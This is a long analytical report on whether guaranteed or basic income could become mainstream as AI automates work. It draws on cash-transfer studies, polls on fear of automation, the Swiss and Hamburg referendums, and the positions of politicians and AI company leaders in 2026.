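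Other results are weaker. Ana De La O (2013) found that Mexican villages that joined a cash programme early gave more votes to the governing party, but a reanalysis by Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) found no such effect. In Brazil, *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* found that incumbents' gains were small and short-lived, and shrank further after accounting for differences between municipalities. The Mexican and Brazilian programmes required families to meet conditions such as sending their children to school, so these results may not fully apply to unconditional payments.

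Maricá, a Brazilian municipality near Rio de Janeiro, comes closer to a guaranteed income. It pays many of its poorer residents about $35 a month in a local currency. Victor Araújo estimated that the payments raised turnout by about 3 percentage points. Kerler and Araújo (2025), in *Distributive politics and asymmetric participation*, argue that residents needed to register as voters to get the money and weren't sure that officials would distribute it fairly, so the incumbent's supporters had more reason to register than opponents did. The payments could therefore raise turnout and help a mayor win re-election without making people keener on democracy or changing anyone's mind. An automatic payment to every resident would remove the incentive to register.

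### How a programme could create its own defenders

The theory of policy feedback is the main reason to think that a permanent government scheme would have larger political effects. Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies shape later politics as well as resulting from it. They give people resources and a reason to organise. People also learn from policies how the government regards them and what it does for them.

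Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that Social Security helped make older Americans some of the country's most active citizens. As pensions grew, older people gained more money, the freedom to retire and a strong interest in what Congress did. When politicians proposed cuts in the 1980s, many pensioners wrote to Congress in protest. Poor people usually take part in politics less than rich people do, but poorer pensioners were especially active on this issue because they had the most to lose.

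OpenResearch's trial could not have produced anything like this. A charity provided the money, so no election could extend the payments, and recipients knew from the start that they would stop after three years. Recipients were scattered across two states, with no organisation to bring them together and no politician asking for their votes. The results are good evidence that extra income alone doesn't change adults' politics, but weak evidence about how a lasting public programme would affect them.

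For a benefit to change people's politics, they also need to know that it comes from the government. Political scientists call this traceability. Brian Hamel tested it in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (2024) by comparing two job programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly, and it increased support for the Democrats, who had created it. The Public Works Administration paid private firms to do the hiring, and had no such effect.

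Supporters have a political reason to prefer a basic income to a negative income tax, even if the two have identical effects on net income, because the benefit is easier to trace to the policy. Someone at the break-even point receives visible payments under a basic income, which a politician could threaten to take away, but receives nothing under a negative income tax and may not feel any stake in it. But a basic income also makes the tax more visible, and nobody knows whether people who roughly break even would think of themselves as recipients or taxpayers.

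The best evidence on a permanent payment comes from Alaska, where the dividend usually arrives about a month before election day. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, found that a 10% (about $190) larger dividend raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was strongest among young and poor people. This fits the theory, because Alaska's governor can cut the dividend and candidates campaign on it. But only about ten such elections had been held since the payments began, so a few unusual years could strongly influence the result.

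Any political effect also takes time, and a programme may end before recipients begin to defend it. American parents received the monthly payments of the 2021 child tax credit for only six months. In Finland, the governing parties lost interest in basic income soon after the trial began. Trials also involve few voters, so raising turnout by 2.9 percentage points among 2,000 recipients adds only 58 votes.

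### What would test the theory

The ideal test would be a government payment with no end date, introduced in random order so that some places got it years before others. Researchers could then compare how people voted in each place. They could also see what recipients did when someone proposed cutting the payment, which matters more than whether they say in a survey that they like the money.

Some existing schemes could provide part of the answer. Kenya is due to hold elections in 2027, when only the villages that GiveDirectly randomly assigned to 12 years of payments will still be receiving monthly money. Comparing votes in these villages with votes in the others would show whether expecting payments to continue affects how people vote, although the money comes from a charity rather than the government. South Korea's rural payments do come from the government, and the first ten counties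 had been receiving them for about four months when the country held local elections in June 2026. Researchers could compare voting there with voting in similar counties outside the scheme, but they would have to separate existing residents from people who had moved in for the money.

If policy feedback works for guaranteed income, recipients should become more willing than similar non-recipients to contact politicians about the scheme and to vote against those who would cut it. This difference should grow the longer the payments last. If no difference appeared after two or three elections, despite a real threat to the payments, supporters could no longer count on recipients to protect the scheme.

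## Whether fear of automation makes voters want a basic income

Voters have to want a guaranteed income before there are any recipients to defend it. Supporters often expect that people will see machines taking jobs, conclude that their own are at risk, and demand an income that doesn't depend on work.

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But far fewer feel threatened themselves, and an international survey suggests that people who feel threatened are only slightly more likely than others to support a basic income. When pollsters make Americans choose, most would rather have the government create jobs than send money.

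### Expecting job losses without feeling at risk

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). Only 5% expected more jobs.

People worry less about their own work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. In 2024 the OECD surveyed more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, and about 35% thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was over 50% in Turkey and South Korea but about 20% in Austria and Estonia. The share was similar at every level of education, whereas earlier automation mostly threatened people with less schooling.

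Even these figures may reflect people's mood more than their expectations. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 poll in which 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason, including AI. Merely mentioning AI seems to have made people more anxious. Yet AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other over the previous year.

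People are also poor judges of their own risk from automation. Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson surveyed 3,600 Americans online in November 2019 for *They're Coming for You!*. Respondents rated the danger to nurses and fast-food workers much as experts did, but their ratings of their own jobs had little to do with the experts' estimates. So the workers most exposed to automation may not be the ones who ask for protection from it.

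### How the question changes the answer

Americans preferred guaranteed work to guaranteed income long before AI. In 1968 Gallup asked about guaranteeing a family of four at least $3,200 a year, with the government making up any shortfall. About 36% supported this and 58% opposed it. When Gallup asked about guaranteeing families enough work to earn the same amount, 78% were in favour. The following year, about 65% of those who had heard of Nixon's plan approved of it. The plan guaranteed only half as much, and Nixon had presented it as "workfare".

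In 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University asked about a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48% supported it. SciPol's *Gallup poll* reports that support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. In 2020 Pew asked about $1,000 a month for every adult, without mentioning AI, and 45% were in favour.

Support is higher when AI companies would pay. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, reported that 59% of voters supported taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. In a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes such schemes, 62% supported taxing technology companies to give every American a basic income, according to The Western Journal. Pollsters on opposite sides got similar results, so political bias probably doesn't explain these majorities.

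Support also depends on which answers a survey offers. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults picked any policies they liked from a list. The most popular was an "AI dividend" for all Americans, funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres, but only 40% picked it. Retraining got 37%, and the difference could be chance. When Blue Rose Research made people choose between direct income support and the creation of "good-paying jobs", only 17% chose income support.

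| Poll | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1968 | At least $3,200 a year for a family of four | 36% |
| Gallup, 1968 | Enough work to earn $3,200 a year | 78% |
| Gallup–Northeastern, 2017 | Basic income for people who lose jobs to AI | 48% |
| Pew, 2020 | $1,000 a month for every adult | 45% |
| Heartland–Rasmussen, 2025 | Basic income for everyone, funded by a tax on technology companies | 62% |
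| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Direct income support, when the alternative is new jobs | 17% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI dividend for everyone, picked from a list | 40% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Basic income funded by a tax on AI companies | 59% |

With questions this different, the table can't show whether support has risen as AI has improved.

### Who pays, and what opponents say

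Support drops sharply when people would have to pay for a basic income themselves. In the Gallup–Northeastern poll, 80% of supporters wanted companies to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% of supporters, or about 22% of all adults, were willing to pay more themselves. Around the time of Finland's experiment, about 70% of Finns supported a basic income, but only 35% did once pollsters told them income taxes would have to rise.

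The majorities for a basic income funded by AI companies are therefore fragile. If AI sales were $200 billion a year, the 10% surcharge discussed earlier would raise $74 a year per adult. Anyone who was open with voters about this would have to propose either a tiny payment or a tax on many more people.

The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, describes a national survey on 79 economic policies in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. Sixty-one policies had more supporters than opponents, and the top twelve each had at least 70% support. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on income support, taxation or ownership. CSAIP warns that some policies big enough for the problem will struggle to win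 public support.

One-sentence arguments are a mild test compared with an election campaign, in which opponents can repeat the cost for months.

### Work before cash

In the Blue Rose poll, 54% wanted the government to prioritise creating jobs for people who lose theirs to AI, three times the share who preferred direct payments, and 15% wanted it to do neither. Even Kamala Harris's voters preferred jobs, by 57% to 21%. Data for Progress found the same order but a much smaller gap, with 74% supporting a job-creation programme, 74% training, 70% larger unemployment benefits and 59% a basic income. It asked voters about each use of the tax separately, so they could support all four. Many people seem to accept a basic income as long as it doesn't replace something they like better.

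*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document. The Blue Rose report's last slide does compare how well different topics win votes for Democrats. "Good-paying jobs" is also a flattering description of work that a government has yet to create. But Gallup found a similar preference in 1968, when no party was campaigning on AI.

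Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that they still preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards a basic income, and middle-aged people were more evenly divided. Fewer than 30% of young people welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working. Most people don't currently see the end of paid work as a liberation, though they may change their minds if they ever live in such a world.

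Much of this recent evidence comes from Blue Rose, which also carried out CSAIP's survey. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* lists the firm's David Shor among the centre's founders. Polls from other firms would make the size of the preference for jobs more certain.

Public ownership may be more popular than a basic income. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Like a tax on AI companies, such a fund appears to cost voters nothing.

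### What people who feel threatened want

Figures from the OECD survey compare people who think AI is likely to take their job with people who don't, adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security.

| Policy | Support among those who feel threatened | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Larger unemployment benefits | about half | slightly less |
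| Adult training | about 53% | over 60% |

Support for basic income is only about 5 percentage points higher among people who feel threatened by automation than among those who feel safe. Even if fear caused the whole difference, doubling the share of people who feel threatened, from 35% to 70%, would raise overall support by less than 2 points. Fear is much more closely linked to support for taxing robots, which might save people's jobs. Training is less popular among people who feel threatened than among those who feel safe, so the large majorities for it include voters who don't expect to need it.

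Respondents who thought many benefit claimants don't deserve the money were more likely to support robot taxes and training, and less likely to support a basic income. In countries with high social spending, people who feared AI were less keen on a basic income than those who feared it elsewhere, perhaps because they already had more protection. Support for robot taxes among people who feared AI was high everywhere.

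In the United States, fear of losing a job to automation seems to affect support for a basic income more among Republicans than among Democrats. Haglin and colleagues measured support on a five-point scale. Republicans who thought machines were very likely to take their job scored about 0.8 points higher than those who thought it not at all likely, after adjusting for ideology, income and other differences. Among Democrats, who mostly supported a basic income anyway, the gap was about 0.3 points. Experts' estimates of the risk to people's jobs had no consistent connection with those people's support. Clau Dermont and David Weisstanner found a similar result in Europe in *Automation and the Future of the Welfare State* (2020). Workers in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, wanted more redistribution than other workers but were no more supportive of a basic income.

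### What happens when researchers raise the fear

Surveys like these can't show whether fear changes people's minds, so researchers have tried to make randomly chosen people more worried about automation.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026. Others read the same text with the year 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts hardly changed support for retraining or a basic income, or people's expectations about when jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because people found it more believable. The experiment therefore shows that it is hard to frighten people with a forecast, but it can't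 show how they would react if they believed it.

A larger, preregistered experiment produced a stronger reaction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement at all. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. Reading it increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%.

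This did not lead respondents to want cash in particular. Support for redistribution rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so fear can't be the whole explanation. Battiston and colleagues also combined a universal income with minimum wages, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits in one measure, so the effect on basic income alone could differ. When they surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

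The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition either. Across the whole experiment, 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians have little reason to campaign on AI when voters are uncertain about it and mostly prefer moderate positions.

Information about a person's own job can have a larger effect. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told a random half the average risk for their occupation, as guessed by other workers in an earlier survey. Hearing a figure at least 50 percentage points higher than their own estimate roughly doubled the basic income workers wanted and raised their preferred tax rate by 4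 percentage points. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to say they would retrain.

A related experiment showed workers videos of AI doing one of the main tasks in their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. Warnings about a person's own job may therefore change minds more than warnings about the economy, but they don't reliably increase support for cash payments.

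### Why correlations and experiments disagree

Party affiliation probably explains some of the link between fear of automation and support for a basic income. The Annenberg poll found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about AI and their work, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Suppose that fear has no effect on anyone's views, and that 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans support a basic income, as in the Gallup–Northeastern poll. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 82 people would be worried, 50 of them Democrats. About 51% of the worried would support a basic income, compared with 44% of the rest. Party differences alone would therefore produce a 7-point gap, which is larger than the one in the OECD survey.

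Political views probably don't fully explain the link between fear of automation and support for a basic income. Haglin and colleagues found a link within each party, and the link in the OECD survey remained after adjusting for beliefs about claimants and the role of government. People whose lives are insecure for other reasons, such as debt or poor health, may both fear automation and want a guaranteed income. Some people may also exaggerate the threat because they already want the policy.

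Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, but reading a few paragraphs may not change what people believe about their own future. The statements that Battiston and colleagues used did not make people more worried about their own jobs and, if anything, made them slightly less worried. Most of these experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, when AI could do far less, so the same warnings might be more convincing now.

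Losing a job affects people's views much more than reading about job losses. For *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), Yotam Margalit interviewed the same Americans repeatedly during and after the 2008 financial crisis. Those who lost their jobs, especially Republicans, became much more supportive of welfare spending, but the effect faded as they found work again. If automation kept many people out of work for years, their support might last longer, but they might still prefer other kinds of help to a basic income.

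### Switzerland and Hamburg

In a referendum in June 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. The proposal would have written it into the constitution but left the amount and funding to parliament. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and a quarter of that for each child. They made automation part of their case, and some marched through Zurich dressed as robots. In Geneva they laid out a poster to ask people what they would do if their income were taken care of. In *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, Nicholson calls it the largest poster ever made.

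The Swiss government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year, about a third of GDP. People's earnings and existing benefits would have covered most of this, leaving about 25 billion to find through new taxes or spending cuts. Ministers also warned that many low-paid people would stop working. In the months after the vote, about a third of Swiss respondents to the European Social Survey favoured a basic income, compared with the 23% of voters who had backed it.

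In October 2025, Hamburg's voters considered a much cheaper proposal, a three-year trial for 2,000 residents that would have cost about €50 million, or roughly €26 for each person in the city. About 63% voted against it, although surveys have usually found that around half of Germans support a basic income. On the same day, a narrow majority approved a stricter climate target for the city, so voters were not rejecting everything that might cost money.

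Fewer than half of those eligible voted in either place, and neither had lost large numbers of jobs to AI.

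## The case that automation will make guaranteed income mainstream, tested

Voters in Switzerland and Hamburg turned down basic income when AI had taken few jobs in either place. People who expect automation to make guaranteed income mainstream think attitudes will change once it takes many more. Their argument has five premises:

1. Job losses will reach white-collar workers, who have more political influence than the factory workers whom earlier machines displaced.
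2. The left and the right can both accept cash payments.
3. AI companies will support them.
4. AI profits will make them affordable.
5. A crisis will make governments act quickly.

Guaranteed income could become mainstream even if some of the premises don't hold. For example, a bad enough crisis might lead to payments even if AI companies opposed them. But the record supports the premises mostly for payments that are temporary, small or limited to certain people.

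### Andrew Yang's campaign in 2020

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, put the automation argument to American voters when he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. He forecast that one in three American workers would lose their jobs to technology within 12 years, according to Stanford HAI's *Universal Basic Income to Offset Job Losses Due to Automation* (2021). He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, funded partly by a value-added tax. The tax, at the 10% rate he suggested, would have raised only about half of the gross cost even if it had covered all consumer spending.

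Yang won about 3% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary and dropped out that night. Unemployment was 3.5%, so he was asking people to vote on a forecast of job losses. Within weeks Congress was sending out cheques, but because of the pandemic, not automation. In 2021 Yang ran for mayor of New York with a much smaller plan, which would have given half a million of the city's poorest residents an average of $2,000 a year. He finished fourth in the Democratic primary.

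That autumn he still called basic income "very much a mainstream policy that we're going to see implemented". He could cite a poll and several city pilots, but five years later Congress has not passed a basic income. His defeat is only weak evidence against the automation argument, because the job losses he predicted had not happened. It does show that warning of future job losses was not enough to win votes.

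### What politicians said in 2026

Politicians in government have become more willing to discuss the idea. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times that the country would need to "soft-land" the industries that AI displaces, with "some sort of UBI, some sort of lifelong learning mechanism as well". *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to fund a basic income. The article's headline says that he called for a basic income, but in the quoted remarks he only named it as an option and did not announce a policy.

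Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in an interview published on 13 October that the government should tax the "extremely high revenue" from AI and spend the money on retraining and on new work in fields such as skilled trades and care. Later that day he told broadcasters that he was not talking about new taxes, although he didn't rule them out for the future (Cornelißen, *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, 2026). He also kept a basic income under consideration as a response to AI's effects on the job market (*Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, 2026). By December he was predicting that AI would bring strong growth and new jobs under the right conditions (*Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, 2026).

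On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. The official answer of his conservative party, the CDU, would have been no. Merz said he had always been somewhat reserved about the idea and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took this as a hint of sympathy. But Merz made no commitment, and less than a year earlier his cabinet had approved harsher penalties for unemployed people who turn down work.

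James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas, went further. In August he proposed an "AI dividend" that would give every citizen a stake in American AI companies. He argued that the companies were building on work that belonged to everyone, so "we want our royalty checks" (Wood, *Talarico outlines economic agenda, pitches ‘New American Dream’ in Arlington*). The stake could be shares, a yearly cheque or both, and he did not specify an amount.

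In November, Talarico became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988. His victory is weak evidence that voters supported the dividend. Basic income advocates described his platform as built around it (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*), but it comes last of the eleven proposals listed in KSAT's *James Talarico rolls out economic agenda* (2026), after items such as a higher minimum wage and universal childcare. His opponent, Ken Paxton, had faced years of legal and ethical controversies, and Talarico campaigned mainly on the cost of living, education and the influence of wealthy donors, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). The nine priorities that Talarico (2026) posted after the election include regulating AI but not the dividend.

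His party's leaders also have other plans for AI. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the Senate, set out an AI agenda in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), it covers electricity bills, scams, safety tests and export controls but includes no cash payment.

### What white-collar workers would ask for

Professionals vote, donate and contact politicians more than manual workers do, so governments may find their job losses harder to ignore. White-collar employment in the United States has been shrinking. But the clearest losses so far are among young people whom firms never hired, and young adults are the age group least likely to vote.

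Experienced professionals also have less to gain from a guaranteed income than other workers. A payment of $12,000 a year would replace only a tenth of a $120,000 salary. People with that much to lose will probably try to keep their jobs first, and some have already succeeded. Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. American dockworkers secured limits on port automation in their latest contract. If professionals lose their jobs, they have more reason to demand benefits linked to their old pay than a flat payment. In 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, equivalent to $31,200 a year, but let the supplement expire after about four months.

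Supporters of guaranteed income can reply that these defences would fail under near-full automation. A union can't protect jobs for long if a competitor does without workers, and a benefit based on past wages doesn't help people who have never earned wages. Cash might then be the only thing left to ask for. But by then many professionals would have lost the money and position that made them influential.

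### Whether the left and the right want the same payment

Milton Friedman and James Tobin both supported a negative income tax, but that alliance broke down over Nixon's plan. Conservatives objected to paying people who didn't work, and the welfare rights movement objected to the amount. Current proposals often leave open whether to pay people who don't work and how much to pay, which makes agreement look closer than it is.

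President Trump told reporters in June that he wanted AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026). He expected them to agree. Bernie Sanders wants a law that would take half the shares in the largest AI companies for the public.

In Texas, both Senate candidates supported a larger child tax credit. Paxton also wanted to make Trump Accounts permanent. These are investment accounts for children, and the government puts $1,000 into one for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If that $1,000 grew by 5% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 at age 18, far too little to replace a wage.

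Basic income was the only response to AI to face strong opposition in a 2022 and 2023 survey of local US politicians (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Only 24% of elected county, city and township officials thought it would benefit the country and 58% disagreed, while 76% supported retraining. Democrats were more favourable to basic income than Republicans. The survey predates most recent advances in AI, so opinions may have shifted, but several Republican states have since banned local guaranteed income payments.

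Automation could remove the main obstacle to agreement on guaranteed income, the dispute over work requirements that divided supporters of Nixon's plan. Requiring people to work makes little sense if there are no jobs. But the dispute could continue for years after AI has taken over most office work, because opponents can point to vacancies as long as some employers, such as care homes, can't find staff.

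### What AI company leaders propose

The heads of three leading AI companies have endorsed sharing the gains from AI, but none is asking for a basic income now.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and says that preventing it comes first. He wants better statistics on job losses, wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. He thinks long-term income support would become necessary only if displacement were large and AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor". In that case, he suggests either investment accounts for everyone or a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He considers people's need for purpose even more important, and thinks policy can mainly buy time to deal with it.

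The economic plan his company published with the essay is more precise about timing. It describes responses to three levels of unemployment, as summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At around 5%, the company recommends measures such as wage insurance, training grants and wider access to investment accounts. At 10%, the priority is larger unemployment benefits. Basic income appears only at "unprecedented" levels, as one of several possible measures. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a government following this plan would still be far from paying a basic income.

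Sam Altman of OpenAI told Nicholas Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, on 30 April that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily. A fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", he said in remarks quoted by Weeks. He now prefers collective ownership "in compute" (the processing power that runs AI) "or in equities or something else".

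OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper that same month, along with taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week and safety nets that start automatically (The Next Web, 2026). Semafor reports that Altman had already offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI, and imagined a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts. He also met Sanders privately just after the senator announced his own plan (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Donated shares would have to be worth an enormous amount to provide a living, because at a 5% annual payout, every $100 billion of stock would pay each American adult about $19 a year.

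Elon Musk makes the largest promise and gives the fewest details. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that "there will be universal high income". He has not specified an amount, a tax or a law, so this is a prediction and not yet a policy.

### What the companies stand to gain

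AI companies have good commercial reasons to talk about sharing wealth, because frightened voters may demand strict regulation or a ban. Trump made this point when he said that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better". Payments in computing power would also give people more of what AI companies sell. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of OpenAI's paper called its proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Weeks warns that privately controlled schemes would make citizens depend on corporations, and argues for public laws and progressive taxes instead.

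Support from business leaders can help even when it is self-interested. Companies need customers with money to spend, and some business leaders helped make the negative income tax respectable in the 1960s. But business groups were divided once there was a bill to vote on, with the National Association of Manufacturers supporting Nixon's plan and the US Chamber of Commerce campaigning against it.

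The economist Ioana Marinescu sees a similar risk with AI. She told Rogelberg that the people who benefit might later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She suggested that people are easier to persuade now because nobody yet knows who will benefit. This is a good argument for transferring shares or passing a tax early, before a few companies have most of the profits and the lobbying power that comes with them.

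So far AI companies have given modest sums. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and has committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme. That would give about 29,000 people $12,000 each for one year. A stronger test is whether AI companies will lobby for a specific tax on themselves.

The AI industry can spend heavily on politics. In April the New York congressional candidate Alex Bores proposed an AI dividend that would fund direct payments if AI displaced workers on a large scale. AI-funded political groups were increasing their spending against him at the time, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). They opposed him mainly over his AI safety law, so their spending is not evidence that the industry dislikes dividends.

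### Whether AI profits would go to a guaranteed income

Amodei expects rapid growth to create a tax base large enough for everyone to share. He could be right in the long run, but a $12,000 basic income would take nearly all of today's corporate profits.

Even a large windfall would have many claimants. The US government already borrows about $2 trillion a year. Talarico's dividend competed with ten other proposals, and the bills by Greg Casar and Mark Kelly would spend the revenue from new AI taxes mainly on work and training. Wildberger also wanted the money for retraining. His quick retreat suggests governments may hesitate to tax an industry they are trying to attract, even when the tax would pay for something popular.

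Supporters can answer that a public fund holding shares would set the money aside in advance, so that it would not have to compete with other spending in every budget. Alaska's experience is only partly reassuring, because its fund has held up much better than its dividend.

### Whether a crisis would force governments to act

Governments can send out cash quickly. Congress approved the first pandemic cheques two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, and the money began to arrive in mid-April. If millions of people lost their jobs to AI within a few months, Congress could do the same.

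The Great Depression is a better guide to which policies last. Unemployment in the United States reached about 25% in 1933. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana won millions of followers with a plan that guaranteed every family an income of at least $2,000 a year. Congress instead created public jobs, unemployment insurance and Social Security pensions based on past work. Even in a crisis of that size, the government tied most help for people of working age to employment.

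In the 1930s, though, most politicians expected private jobs to return. If AI could do nearly everything, neither insurance based on past wages nor temporary public jobs would solve the problem, so there would be fewer alternatives to a guaranteed income than there were then.

If firms simply stop hiring, the slow loss of jobs has no clear start and may never feel like an emergency. The unemployment rate can even fall as jobs disappear, as it did in the United States in November 2026. Automatic safety nets like those OpenAI proposes could take effect without waiting for a political decision, but they would fail if they relied on the unemployment rate alone. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and workers' share of national income.

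### How it could arrive under another name

A government might introduce most of a guaranteed income without calling it one. An AI dividend is the most obvious way, because it sounds like a return on property rather than welfare. The payment would have no conditions, but it would be too small to live on. Sanders's fund would pay at most about $85 a month.

A refundable tax credit, which pays people even if they owe no tax, could provide an income floor. If Congress also paid the maximum Earned Income Tax Credit to parents with no earnings, the credit would become a negative income tax, with a guarantee of a little over $5,500 for a parent of two at 2017 rates. Removing the earnings rule from the child tax credit would have a similar effect. Both Texas candidates wanted a larger child credit, so this route is the easiest to imagine in the United States. However, adults without children would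 get little or nothing from it.

Longer unemployment benefits would be even easier to adopt, since Congress has extended them in past recessions. To turn them into a guaranteed income, Congress would have to remove the time limit, drop the requirement to look for work, and include people who have never had a job. The last two changes would revive the argument about paying people who don't work.

Payments only to workers displaced by AI may appeal most to voters, because the recipients clearly did nothing wrong, but someone has to decide who qualifies. A translator who lost a job when the employer bought AI software has a good case, but a graduate whom the same employer never hired can't prove that the software was the reason. The government could avoid these disputes by covering everyone in certain occupations and adding more as automation spread. If the list grew long enough, checking whether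 people's occupations were on it would take more effort than it saved, and paying everyone on a low income might be simpler.

### Which senses of "mainstream" apply now

| Meaning | Where guaranteed income has met it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments discuss it or pay for pilots | Many countries, including Germany, Finland, South Korea and the United States | Nothing |
| Most voters support it | Some American polls in which technology companies would pay | A majority that is willing to pay more tax |
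| A major party adopts it, or it is in a serious bill | The United States from 1969 to 1972, for families with children. South Korea comes closest now, with a president who supports basic income and is expanding rural payments | A governing party with a national plan, an amount and a tax |
| It becomes law and lasts | Alaska, in small and changing amounts, Canada for families with children, and the US for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled | A lasting payment to all working-age adults that is enough to live on |

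The politicians' statements of 2026 are further evidence that guaranteed income is being discussed. But in the United States, neither party has adopted it, and Democrats were still working out a clear position on AI in September, according to Roll Call.

### Signs to watch

A vote on a specific amount and tax would be more informative than another pilot or speech. Talarico can introduce a bill once he takes office in January 2027, and its details would show whether his dividend would be paid as regular cash. The parties' 2028 presidential platforms will show whether either has gone beyond general promises. A vote in Congress to pay the full child tax credit to parents without earnings would be a larger step than it looks, because the objection to paying people without jobs has defeated almost every broader plan.

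Guaranteed income would be more likely to become mainstream if experienced professionals stayed out of work for long periods while company profits grew, or if wages kept falling from today's 42% of GDP. Polls would be more convincing if majorities still supported a basic income after pollsters told people how much they would pay for it themselves. Abroad, South Korea has to decide whether to continue its rural payments after 2027, and the Marshall Islands will hold an election that year.

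Other developments would make adoption less likely. Displaced clerks and programmers might find new jobs at similar pay, or Congress might pass a large jobs programme that satisfied the demand for action. Competition could push down the price of AI until its makers had little profit to tax. And if AI companies campaign against the taxes that would fund the payments, their leaders' earlier support for sharing the gains will do little to help adoption.
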